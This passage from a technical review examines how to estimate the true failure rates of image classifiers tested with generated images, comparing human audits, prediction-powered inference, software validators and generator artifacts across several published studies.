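A tester can estimate $T$ by having people check a random sample of the mined failures and taking the share that are true failures. Multiplying this estimate by $F$ gives an estimate of $qe$, the rate of true failures among all generated images. The images on which the model agreed with the prompt don't need to be checked for this purpose, since none of them can be a true failure.

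In the example from the start of the section, 456 of 10,000 images are mined failures. People inspect 100 of the 456, chosen at random, and find 21 true failures. The estimate of $T$ is therefore 21%, and a standard 95% interval for a proportion (Wilson's) runs from 14% to 30%. Multiplying by the failure rate of 4.56% gives a true failure rate of 0.96%, with an interval from about 0.65% to 1.4%. The failure rate is also an estimate, but with 10,000 images its uncertainty would widen the interval only slightly. If people had instead inspected 100 images drawn at random from all 10,000, they would have found about one true failure.

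To obtain the model's error rate $e$, the tester must also divide by $q$, and needs a second sample to estimate it, this time from all the images. Dividing by $q$ hardly changes the result when $q = 0.96$, but multiplies it by four if only a quarter of the pictures for a prompt show an envelope.

Comparing two prompts requires a separate audit of each. In the example where the failure rate rose from 1.9% to 9.9%, people would find about 52 true failures per 100 mined failures for the plain prompt and about 9 per 100 for the longer one. The corrected rates would be 0.98% and 0.89%, so the fivefold increase disappears. An audit can also confirm a failure. The bee rate for flies on flowers comes from just 20 images, which a person could inspect in a few minutes. If all 20 showed flies, $T$ would be at least 86% at 95% confidence.

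The sample has to be random, because the model's most confident failures, or those that look best in a figure, can have a quite different share of generator errors than the mined failures as a whole.

Suppose the human checkers also make mistakes, wrongly accepting 5% of the generator errors and wrongly rejecting 5% of the true failures. When $T$ is 21%, they will report about 24%. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the bias: $(0.239 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.21$. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the rates can be estimated from examples whose labels experts have settled, but that one label per item from checkers of unknown reliability generally cannot determine the true share. The correction can be large. Guo's annotator judged 41% of a sample from the non-ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, another set of difficult images, to be wrongly labeled.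 The same annotator had missed 4 of 14 known label errors in a control set, and allowing for such misses raised the estimate to 57%, with an interval from 40% to 90% that is wide mostly because the control set was small.

### Getting more from each human check

An interval from 14% to 30% is wide, and human checks are slow. Software can check every mined failure, but its results may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* combines human and software checks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for general scientific use, where a model's predictions are plentiful but trusted measurements are scarce.

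For mined failures, let $s(x)$ be 1 if the software accepts image $x$ as a true failure and 0 if not, and let $a$ be the human verdict on the same scale. People check $n$ images, and the software checks those and $N$ others, written $\tilde{x}$. The estimate is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(x_i) - a_i\big).$$

The first term is the share that the software accepts. The second, called the *rectifier*, is the software's average error on the images that people also checked, and subtracting it removes the bias. The 95% interval is

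$$\hat{T} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{s-a}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{s}}{N}},$$

where the two variances are those of the software's error and of its verdicts. With a large $N$, the width depends almost entirely on how much the software's error varies from image to image.

In a hypothetical larger search, the software accepts 30% of 10,000 mined failures that people haven't checked. People check 100 others and accept 21, while the software accepts the same 21 plus 10 more. The software therefore overestimates the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points on average, and subtracting this from 30% gives an estimate of 20%, give or take 5.9 points. The human verdicts alone would give 21%, with a margin of about 8 points. Reaching the smaller margin without the software would take about 180 human checks.

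If the software's verdicts are poor, combining them with the human checks can give a worse estimate than the human checks alone. A later version therefore multiplies the software's verdicts in both terms by a weight $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only the human checks. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a suitable choice makes its variance no larger than that of the estimate from the human checks alone.

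The human checks must come from the same set of images whose error rate is being estimated, because a judge's accuracy can differ between sets. Guo used two vision-language models as judges. Together they caught 68% of the wrong labels on validation photographs that classifiers had missed, but on ImageNet-A they caught only one of the 14 or so that the annotator had found. Correcting their verdicts with error rates measured on other image sets gave an estimate of 0% to 3% wrong labels, whereas the annotator's labels gave 10%.

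How many labels the method saves depends on the task. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of five ResNets on ImageNet, using each classifier's confidence in its own answers in place of a software judge. The estimates were as precise as those from about 50% more labeled photographs alone. The paper's "synthetic data" are labels that a model assigned to real photographs.

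A tester can reduce the number of checks further by dividing the mined failures into groups (strata), such as one for each prompt. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) estimate each group separately, with its own $\lambda$, and weight the results by group size. They expect the largest gains where the software is more reliable on some groups than on others. This should often be true of generated images, since generator errors cluster by label. A tester learns little more from checking a hundred porcupine images that are all wrong than from checking ten, so the remaining checks should go to prompts with mixed results.

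*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) makes this allocation during the audit. Its method, ATLAS, favors groups in proportion to their number of unchecked items times the estimated spread of the outcomes, while leaving every item some chance of selection. Its intervals also stay valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. With ordinary intervals, a tester who keeps checking until the result looks good enough will be overconfident. On relabeled ImageNet photographs, ATLAS needed a median of 1,394 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 1,539 when it chose images at random. On a noisily labeled version of CIFAR-10, it needed 790 instead of 980. These reductions are modest, and a precise estimate still takes many checks.

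The closest recent uses of these estimators on synthetic tests come from robotics. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats a simulated trial as a prediction of the real one. Researchers run a few trials both in simulation and on a real robot, measure the average difference, and use it to correct many simulated trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same idea to fine manipulation tasks, running the real trials on a random subset of the test scenes. Work with generated images has related aims but uses other methods. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) uses 2,000 images per ImageNet class from Stable Diffusion and from FLUX.1 alongside real photographs, and *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) uses synthetic data to estimate a model's error when the real test set is small.

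An audit of mined failures cannot correct for as much as the robot studies do. A person who confirms that a generated image shows a fly on a flower has ruled out a generator error, but has not learned whether the classifier would make the same mistake on a photograph. Testing that would require a photograph of the same scene, the equivalent of a real robot trial, and researchers often don't have one.

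## How many mined failures survive a check by people or by software?

People who check the mined failures of an image classifier confirm between 4% and 100% of them, depending on the tool that made the images. This range is partly due to how the tools work and partly due to how researchers ask the question. Software can check images more cheaply, but the validators that researchers have compared most closely with human judgment missed most of the bad images.

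### Images that turn into something else

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators against three classifiers. Each generator starts from an image that the classifier gets right, or from a code that represents such an image, and alters it until the classifier's answer changes. The starting images all showed a handwritten 5, a 5 from a house number, or a pizza. The researchers collected 100 failures per generator for each kind of digit. Only four of the generators could produce failures for pizza, and the researchers collected 20 from each. They recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to say what the images showed. Two people judged each image.

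The house numbers kept their label least often. According to counts derived from Riccio and Tonella's percentages, the two assessors agreed about the validity of 366 of the 500 failures and accepted 296 of these. Only 114 of the 296, or 38%, still showed a 5. The other 182 were acceptable pictures of some other digit, so the classifier's new answer may well have been right. Of the valid handwritten digits, 79% kept their label, as did 95% of the valid pizza images.

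The generators differed widely in how often their valid images kept their label. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels, and 99% of its valid handwritten digits kept their label. Sinvad changes the latent vector, a list of numbers from which a generative network produces the whole image, and a small change there can turn a 5 into a 1. Where the assessors agreed, they accepted 90% of Sinvad's house-number images as valid, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5.

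How a tool limits its changes seems to matter as much as which network it uses. For pizza, Sinvad and another tool, Feature Perturbations, both use BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet. Only Feature Perturbations keeps the values inside the network within the range observed during training. All 20 of its pizza images survived the check, compared with 5 of Sinvad's 20. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad's lack of this limit is probably the reason, although 20 images per tool is a small sample.

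Tests can have a high survival rate without being informative. DLFuzz's images survive because the noise it adds leaves them almost identical to the originals. Riccio and Tonella consider such images more relevant to security, where an attacker might add the noise on purpose, than to ordinary use, where a camera would produce it only if it malfunctioned.

### How hard the search pushes

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, three types of generative network run under the same search, which makes it easier to see what the search itself does to the images. If $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for label $i$ and $y$ is the intended label, the search tries to minimize

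$$\sigma_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} \sigma_i(x).$$

This difference is positive while the classifier gives the intended label. The search changes the latent vectors at random, keeps the versions with the lowest difference, and stops at the first image with a negative difference. Every failure therefore lies just past the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer switches.

People change their answer at nearly the same point as an accurate classifier does, so an image that has only just crossed the classifier's boundary may have crossed theirs too. This would also explain why Riccio and Tonella found in an earlier study that failures were more often invalid when the generator was used against a better classifier.

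In the benchmark, 364 people assessed the failures, again with two people per image. At the smaller of two step sizes, Stable Diffusion produced 86 failures that began as teddy bears. The assessors judged 79 of them valid, but only 39 still showed a teddy bear. Of 71 failures that began as pizzas, 70 were valid and 65 still showed a pizza. With the same generator, search and classifier, the share of true failures was 45% for teddy bears and 92% for pizzas. A teddy bear may resemble more things that it can gradually turn into, such as other toys and real animals, but the benchmark did not test this explanation.

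Starting the search with larger steps had mixed effects on the share of failures that were valid and kept their label. With all three networks pooled, the share fell from 20% to 11% for house numbers and from 67% to 62% for pizza, but rose from 23% to 32% for handwritten digits and from 38% to 42% for teddy bears. The benchmark reports no clear evidence of harm. However, the two settings fix only the initial step. The search doubles the step whenever an iteration brings no improvement, so a run that starts with small steps can end with large ones. The comparison is therefore a weak test of how far the search can move an image before it becomes invalid or its label changes.

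Weissl and colleagues provide better evidence that restraint helps. Their method, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable network to a frozen diffusion model. It first generates an ordinary image $x$ and then adjusts the small network until the new image $x'$ receives a chosen wrong label $t$. The quantity it minimizes is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_F + \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), t).$$

The first term measures how much the pixels have changed, which discourages changes that the failure does not require. The second term, the cross-entropy, is large when the classifier's score for $t$ is low. HyNeA can calculate which adjustment reduces their sum, so it needs only about 25 classifier evaluations per ImageNet failure.

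The researchers compared HyNeA with two other methods. Mimicry deliberately mixes in the wrong object by blending the original image's latent vector with one from another class. GIFTbench, whose description matches the diffusion search in the benchmark, adds random noise to latent vectors and recombines them. People judged whether the intended object was present in each image ("yes", "no" or "unsure") and rated the image's realism, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The share of "yes" answers was 79% for HyNeA, 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench. The share of "unsure" answers was 2.5% for HyNeA and 7.5% for each of the others. Realism was 0.75 for HyNeA, 0.39 for Mimicry and 0.44 for GIFTbench.

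These percentages come from only 20 images each for HyNeA and Mimicry and four for GIFTbench. About ten people rated each image, which makes the verdicts on those four images more reliable but does not make the images more representative. In the benchmark, the same kind of search with Stable Diffusion kept the label in 104 of 157 teddy bear and pizza failures, or 66%. The raters also disagreed fairly often. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

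Weissl and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which controls how strongly HyNeA adjusts its network at each step. Higher rates found failures faster, but people rated the resulting images as less realistic. Lowering the rate below about one in a million hardly improved quality, and a single image could take up to 20 minutes. The benchmark's two step sizes did not reveal this loss of realism at higher rates. The experiment did not measure whether the images kept their labels.

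### What the raters are asked

Searching for the decision boundary is a severe test of whether generated images keep their labels. Other tools only change an image's description and check whether the classifier fails. Of these tools, *DILLEMA* is the only one covered here for which people checked both the mined failures and the generated images in general, and the results of the two checks are inconsistent.

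DILLEMA writes a caption for a photograph, has a language model change details that should not affect the label, and generates a new image from the altered caption and the photograph's outlines. Five people judged each image, and the researchers discarded any verdict on which fewer than four agreed. Of 300 randomly chosen images, 299 kept their label. But of 100 images that the classifier ResNet18 got wrong, people judged only 82.7% valid.

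The figure should be lower for the failures, because bad images are overrepresented among them, but this can't explain the whole gap. ResNet18 failed on 53.29% of all the generated images. If 17.3% of those failures were bad images, then bad images made up at least $0.533 \times 0.173 = 9.2\%$ of the whole set, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28, but people found only one. If one image in 300 is bad, bad images would be only 0.6% of ResNet18's failures even if it failed on every one of them.

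Chance alone cannot explain the gap. Since 82.7% of 100 images is not a whole number, the researchers probably dropped some images for lack of agreement. If 17 of 98 images were bad, the 95% interval for the share of bad images runs from 11% to 26%. Even 11% would imply about 18 bad images in the random sample.

The difference must therefore come from the questions or the choice of images. The DILLEMA paper mentions "two types of questions" but does not print them. It describes checking whether the random images had kept their labels and whether the failures were "valid and interpretable by humans". The first check may have given people the label and asked them to confirm it, while the second may have required them to recognize the object or may have rejected images for looking odd. The paper also does not state that the 100 failures were a random sample of all failures.

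DILLEMA's main finding does not depend on which check is right. Correcting ResNet18's failure rate with the lower figure leaves 44%, and the random sample suggests about 53%. The choice matters more when the result is applied to other classifiers. DILLEMA multiplies the average failure rate of three ResNets, 47.0%, by 82.7% to get 38.9%. But people checked only the failures of ResNet18, the weakest of the three. ResNet152 failed on 42.3% of the images. If the same bad images, 9.2% of the total, also caused failures there, only 78% of ResNet152's failures were true failures.

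Naming the label in the question tends to raise the survival rate. A person shown an object halfway between a chair and a stool may answer "yes" to both "Is this a chair?" and "Is this a stool?", but can pick only one label from a list. Riccio and Tonella gave their assessors four options for a pizza image: pizza, the label the classifier had given, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". The benchmark offered eleven options, including eight labels that its classifier often gave by mistake. Both studies used BigGAN to make pizza failures. All 20 images from Feature Perturbations survived with four options, while 36 of 87 survived in the benchmark at the smaller step size. The different answer options make these percentages hard to compare, though they may not explain the whole gap, because the search methods also differed.

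Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) asked a more lenient question in *LANCE*. Their tool edits a photograph by changing one element of its caption, such as the background or an adjective. They asked 15 people whether the original label was "still plausible" for 50 edited images, and 95% of the answers were yes. The rate was 99% for adjective changes and 93% for background changes. The images were selected at random, not because a model had failed on them. One bad edit in LANCE turned a typewriter, in a photograph labeled "space bar", into a stapler, which has no space bar.

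Even if 95% of the labels are correct, the other 5% matter because the tested classifiers lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on the edited images. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 85.4% of the original photographs and 81.2% of the edited images correctly, a drop of 4.2 points. If 5% of the edited images no longer show the intended object and the classifier never gives the old label for them, accuracy falls by $0.05 \times 85.4 = 4.3$ points with no new mistakes by the classifier. The same calculation gives 4.0 of the 5.8 points that ResNet-50 lost. The 5% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 images, so ConvNeXt's drop may come mostly from new mistakes or entirely from bad labels.

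*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has the most elaborate human check. The benchmark contains images that four models all misclassified, generated with Stable Diffusion to show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. Graduate students screened these shared failures, and Mechanical Turk workers then evaluated a sample. Ten workers judged each image, answering whether they could recognize the desired object and whether the object shown could be used as the desired object. Every batch also contained control images. One clearly showed the object, one clearly did not, and two appeared twice to test consistency. The researchers discarded all answers from anyone who failed a control.

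After these exclusions, 679 workers reached 91.09% agreement. This figure leaves out the bad images that the students had already removed, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many there were, so it does not give the share of mined failures that survived. The number removed would be valuable because failures were rare enough for generator errors to make up a large share of them. CLIP, one of the models used to select the failures, got about 94% of the original pool right. The question about use is also easy to satisfy, since people can sit on many things that they would not call a chair.

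### The rates side by side

The table gives every rate as a share of all images checked. In Riccio and Tonella's study and the benchmark, an image counts as valid only if both assessors accepted it. The rates for HyNeA, Mimicry, GIFTbench and LANCE are shares of individual answers.

| Source | Images | Number | Valid | Intended label kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Riccio and Tonella | Failures, handwritten digits | 500 | 92% | 72% |
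| | Failures, house numbers | 500 | 59% | 23% |
| | Failures, pizza | 80 | 80% | 76% |
| *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (smaller step) | Failures, diffusion, house numbers | 66 | 39% | 23% |
| | Failures, diffusion, teddy bear | 86 | 92% | 45% |
| | Failures, diffusion, pizza | 71 | 99% | 92% |
| | Failures, BigGAN, teddy bear | 85 | 74% | 27% |
| | Failures, BigGAN, pizza | 87 | 89% | 41% |
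| Weissl and colleagues | Failures, HyNeA | 20 | – | 79% |
| | Failures, Mimicry | 20 | – | 29% |
| | Failures, GIFTbench | 4 | – | 46% |
| *DILLEMA* | Failures of ResNet18 | 100 | 82.7% | – |
| | Random images | 300 | – | 99.7% |
| Prabhu and colleagues | Random images | 50 | – | 95% |

Checking only validity can greatly overstate the number of true failures. For diffusion images of teddy bears, 92% of the failures were valid, but only 45% were true failures. If the generator tends to turn one object into another, a study that checks only whether an image shows something recognizable will miss most of the false failures.

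The rates also depend on how a study treats disagreements between assessors, especially for ambiguous images, which are common when a search stops at the decision boundary. If half of all people would accept an image, two assessors will both accept it a quarter of the time, both reject it a quarter of the time and disagree the other half. Riccio and Tonella exclude disagreements from their percentages, whereas the benchmark keeps them in the total, where they count against the generator. DILLEMA's rule that four of five raters must agree would exclude the image 62.5% of the time. LANCE and HyNeA average the answers, so the image would count as half a success.

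The treatment of disputed images makes a large difference for the house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study. True failures are 23% of all 500 images but 31% of the 366 on which the assessors agreed. If all 134 disputed images were true failures, the share would be 50%. Discarding disputed images is reasonable when building a clean test set, but less reasonable when estimating how often the generator goes wrong, since an image that people cannot agree on is itself a fault of the generator.

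There is much less evidence for detectors and other models that locate objects. Weissl and colleagues also produced failures of YOLOv8, an object detector, in generated street scenes, but they asked people only about the ImageNet images. In the DILLEMA study, people checked 100 altered driving scenes, in which a model had to assign every pixel to a category such as road or pedestrian. This task demands more of the generator than classification does, because everything in the scene has to stay in place. The reviewers found the road still present in 98.9% of the usable cases and vehicles in all 24, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13. The tested model's accuracy on pedestrians fell by 34 percentage points on the altered scenes, perhaps partly because some pedestrians had disappeared.

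### Can software do the checking?

Many pipelines use software instead of people to remove bad images. Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, on the images that people had assessed. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

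The validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle uses the reconstruction errors on the training images to set a threshold that only 0.01% of such images should exceed. DAIV also uses a set of images that do not belong, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

On average, the validators agreed with people in 78% of cases. A program that accepted every image would have scored 88% on the same average, because most of the images were valid.

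The validators missed most of the images that people had judged invalid. Of 95 such images, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of these were house numbers made by DeepJanus, a generator that redraws digits as black-and-white outlines. Among the DeepJanus house numbers on which people had agreed, DAIV rejected every image and SelfOracle all but one. Both rejected all 46 that people could read. Outside this group, DAIV rejected 10 of 65 invalid images and SelfOracle rejected none.

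Filtering all the images with DAIV would have raised the share of valid ones from 90% to 92%, but it would also have discarded 216 of the 819 that people had accepted. SelfOracle would have given about the same improvement and discarded 107 of them. Many of the discarded images were handwritten digits on backgrounds that were not completely black. People barely notice this, but the autoencoder's training images had only black backgrounds.

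ImageNet causes the opposite problem. Its photographs are so varied that an autoencoder trained on them learns to reconstruct almost any texture. Both validators accepted all 20 of Sinvad's pizza images. People agreed with one another on ten of those images, and they rejected four of the ten. Riccio and Tonella describe one of the rejected images as an incoherent patchwork. Each part resembles something in the training photographs, but the whole shows no object.

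Even a perfect validator that checks whether images resemble the training data would miss the most common fault among the house numbers, because a 5 that has become a clear 1 still resembles that data.

### Filters that repeat the tested model's mistakes

To check the label, a filter has to relate the image to words, usually with CLIP. A simple filter keeps an image if its CLIP vector is close enough to that of the intended label. Another option is to ask a vision-language model a question, such as "Is there a fly in this picture?", and keep the image if the answer is yes. Questions can cover details that a single similarity score may miss, such as whether the fly is on a flower.

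LANCE uses CLIP to check the edit. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's encoders for images and texts, $x$ and $c$ the original image and caption, and $x'$ and $c'$ the edited ones. The filter calculates how well the change in the image matches the change in the caption:

$$\cos\big(E_I(x') - E_I(x),\; E_T(c') - E_T(c)\big).$$

If an edit to the caption moves a dog from a lawn to a beach, the image vector should move in the corresponding direction. A second rule requires the new image to match the new caption better than the old one. Neither rule directly tests whether the dog is still there. For that, LANCE relies mainly on an earlier step, in which a language model compares each edit with the label and discards edits that come too close to it. On 500 hand-labeled captions, this text filter wrongly kept 1.6% and wrongly removed 2.8%. But it cannot detect when the image editor has erased the dog.

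An imperfect filter can still help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's. Suppose it keeps a share $r$ of the true failures and a share $w$ of the other mined failures. If $T$ is the share of true failures before filtering, the share $T'$ afterwards satisfies

$$\frac{T'}{1-T'} = \frac{r}{w}\cdot\frac{T}{1-T}.$$

In the earlier example of a model with a 1% error rate, $T = 21\%$. A filter that keeps 90% of the true failures and 10% of the rest raises the share of true failures to about 70%.

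A filter that shares an encoder with the tested model can discard real failures. In the extreme case, the tested model is a CLIP classifier, and the filter keeps an image only if the same CLIP model, with the same label texts, scores the intended label highest. A mined failure is an image for which CLIP scores another label highest, so the filter removes every failure, whether or not the image shows the intended label.

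Real filters are rarely that circular, because they use a threshold or a different wording. Some failures get through, but the filter still tends to reject the images that confuse the shared encoder. If it keeps 30% of the true failures and 10% of the rest, $T'$ is 44%, and the search has lost 70% of the mistakes it was meant to find. The measured failure rate will also look better than it should. Vision-language models do not necessarily solve this, because many of them use an image encoder from the CLIP family.

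Prabhu and colleagues used CLIP to filter their images and also tested CLIP on them. Their filter checks the edit rather than the label, so the bias could go the other way and exaggerate CLIP's failures. It keeps images in which CLIP strongly detects the new background, and those may be the most likely to mislead it. CLIP lost the most accuracy of the four models, 8.0 points, but it was also the only one not trained on ImageNet's labels, so the filter's contribution can't be determined from this result.

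A filter with a different encoder can still discard images that are hard but correctly labelled. Zhang and colleagues tested several vision-language models on ImageNet-D, whose images people had already screened. Each model had to choose between the true label and the wrong label that CLIP scored highest. LLaVA chose correctly for 49.7% of the images and MiniGPT-4 for 72.0%, compared with 79.3% and 88.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If LLaVA had filtered the test set with this question, it would have discarded half of the images. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones should do better, but any judge will make more mistakes on images selected because similar models failed on them.

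Filters also make the opposite mistake: the two vision-language judges in Guo's study accepted nearly all the wrong labels in ImageNet-A.

### Leaving the doubtful cases to people

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) divide the checking between people and software in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. They developed their method, HiL-TV, with SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for anomalies at sites such as power-grid facilities. The company alters photographs taken in one climate to imitate another, for instance by adding snow to a Korean scene before using the software in Canada. Some altered images are useless because the snow hides everything, and others because snowflakes appear where none could be.

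HiL-TV compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures. Some compare pixels or textures, while others compare the internal representations of pretrained networks. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns from examples labeled by people which combinations of values indicate a valid alteration. It then judges the remaining pairs as follows:

1. The classifier predicts whether each pair is valid and reports its confidence.
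2. The program accepts every prediction whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold.
3. A person labels a batch drawn at random from the pairs that remain.
4. The classifier trains again with the new labels, and the process repeats until no pairs are left.

A higher threshold sends more pairs to people and should reduce mistakes. HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97.0% on the company's images and a public dataset. Of the pairs it labeled valid, 96.7% were valid, and it identified 99.5% of all valid pairs. Using several measures improved average accuracy by 4.6% over a method based on a single measure of visual information and by 15.0% over one based on an autoencoder's error. Repeated human labeling added another 7.5%.

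HiL-TV's results are much better than those of the autoencoders in Riccio and Tonella's study, but it requires an original image for comparison and many labels, which a search with text prompts can't always provide. It cannot check an image of a fly generated from text alone, because there is no original. In the comparison with the older methods, people had labeled between 25% and 75% of each dataset beforehand.

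The accuracy would also probably be lower on mined failures, where bad images are more common. If the three averages are treated as a single set of results, they imply that about 77% of the pairs were valid and that HiL-TV accepted roughly one invalid pair in nine. If only 21% of the images were valid and HiL-TV made mistakes at the same rates, just 70% of the images it accepted would be valid. This is a rough calculation from averages over two datasets, but it shows why a validator needs to be tested on mined failures, not only on typical generated images.

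In HiL-TV, people see only the pairs the classifier is unsure about, so they never see its confident mistakes. They also don't label a random sample of images, which would be needed to estimate the overall share that are valid. A tester can fix both problems by also sending people a small random sample of the images the software has already classified.

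## Can a correctly drawn image still mislead because it is not a photograph?

A person checking a failure found with generated images may confirm that the picture shows a crayfish and that the classifier called it something else. The failure is real, but the classifier might never make the same mistake on a photograph. The generator may have left traces that disturb the classifier, used a style or layout that is rare in photographs, or drawn the crayfish in an unusual color such as blue. These differences can also make generated images too easy to classify and hide a real weakness.

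### Traces of decoding and editing

In many generators, including Stable Diffusion, the diffusion network produces a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns it into pixels. Compression loses some fine detail, which the decoder replaces with plausible texture. This texture may look right to a person, but it differs from what a camera would have recorded.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, measured this loss. They passed photographs from 200 ImageNet classes through the encoders and decoders of three generators without changing anything else, trained a ResNet-50 on the results, and tested it on untouched photographs. Accuracy was 73.0% after training on the originals and 69.7% to 70.6% after training on the reconstructions. When the images were filtered to keep only fine detail, using reconstructions instead of originals lowered accuracy from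 51.6% to about 37%. With only coarse detail, accuracy fell from 64.5% to about 63%, so the damage is mostly in the fine detail. This was a training experiment and did not measure how many test failures a decoder causes, but classifiers that rely on fine texture are probably the most affected.

Editing tools can leave other traces. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) edit chest X-rays to test diagnostic models. They found that a tool that redraws only a marked region can leave a sharp edge around it, while a tool that works without a marked region can change things that should stay fixed. LANCE, the photograph editor by Prabhu and colleagues, moved the borders of the lungs when applied to X-rays. The original lung outline then no longer fits, so a model that traces the new border correctly gets a worse score.

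Some vision models clearly encode whether an image is generated. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far each image's vector lies along the line between the text vectors of "an AI-generated image" and "a real image". A refined version of this score separated generated from real images with an average AUC of 98.2% over 24 test sets, and 96.3% on eight sets from recently released generators. The AUC is the probability that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one. The signal's strength depends on the vision model. With the two short descriptions, the average scores of generated and real images were more than two standard deviations apart in two recent models, but only 0.3 standard deviations apart in an older CLIP model.

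A model that can tell generated images from photographs will not necessarily mislabel the animals in them. The result shows only that information about an image's origin is available to the model and could affect its other answers. File format can also help separate the two kinds of image, because real images in such collections are mostly JPEGs and generated ones mostly PNGs. A tester can avoid this by saving both kinds the same way. The AUC was still 94.6% under the least favorable pairing of formats, so format does not explain most of the separation.

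### When the search optimizes the image

Wiles and colleagues changed only the prompt and used only the classifier's answers. Other searches, such as HyNeA by Weissl and colleagues, use the tested model's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the model's scores. Such a search can find textures that fool the model but would never appear in a photograph.

Suppose that, close to a given image, the score for the correct label is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights $w_i$. Changing each of the $d$ values by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction lowers the score by

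$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

Random changes of the same size as the harmful pattern mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the pattern moves the score $\sqrt{d}$ times as far as typical random noise. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the factor is about 388. A pattern too faint for a person to notice can therefore change the answer, but sensor noise would almost never produce it. Researchers call an image altered in this way an *adversarial example*.

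Searching through a generator's settings instead of an image's pixels limits the changes to what the generator can draw. But the generator can draw fine texture too, so the search can still find adversarial examples, which are small changes that flip the model's answer. HyNeA's penalty on pixel changes helps preserve the label, but it does not solve this problem because it favors the smallest change that flips the answer.

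Accuracy can fall much further when generated images are optimized to cause errors. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the animal from each photograph and used a diffusion model to redraw the background. A ResNet-50 lost 13.35 percentage points of accuracy when they steered the background toward visual complexity, and 29.92 points when they steered it toward whatever raised a classifier's error. That classifier was a separate model, so the effect carried over to models not used in the optimization.

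These backgrounds may mislead a model through faint texture or through their visible content. Li and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, and it lost even more accuracy, 37.87 points. If faint texture were the main cause, that training should have helped, so visible content is the more likely explanation, although the experiment doesn't separate the two.

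Testing other models can identify failures that are specific to one network. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 unoptimized generated images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them, and models trained on more data failed on 39% to 53%. If an optimized image fools only the model used in the search, adversarial texture is a plausible cause. An image that fools several models may still contain adversarial changes or have a wrong label, since both kinds of failure can transfer between models.

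### Empty plates and blue crayfish

Distribution drift can make a classifier fail on generated images even when they have no strange textures. Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of the plates. Nearly all of these plates were empty, unlike those in ImageNet, so the grass may not have caused the failures.

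To separate the two causes, the researchers used Textual Inversion, which teaches a generator a new "word" from example images. It changes only the word's vector, not the generator, until the word helps the generator reproduce the examples. Plates generated with a word learned from ImageNet's plates looked much more like the originals. The classifier recognized 90% of these plates without grass and 75% with it. When the prompt specified empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. The classifier therefore has moderate trouble with grass but severe trouble with empty plates. The researchers' own photographs of plates supported this explanation.

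The classifier's weakness on empty plates is real, so the test found something true but attached the wrong description to it. In other cases, the description may be right while the rate is misleading. Wiles and colleagues looked through 100 of Imagen's crayfish and found that 9% were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature. If $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of generated images with attribute $a$ and $e(a)$ is the tested model's error rate on them, its overall error rate is

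$$\hat{F} = \sum_a \hat{p}(a)\,e(a).$$

For example, a classifier might fail on 10% of blue crayfish and 0.5% of the others. With Imagen's colors, its overall error rate would be about 1.36%, but with natural colors it would be 0.50%. Blue crayfish would account for two thirds of the failures in the test and almost none in nature. The failures would be genuine, but their frequency in the test would mislead a researcher deciding what to fix first.

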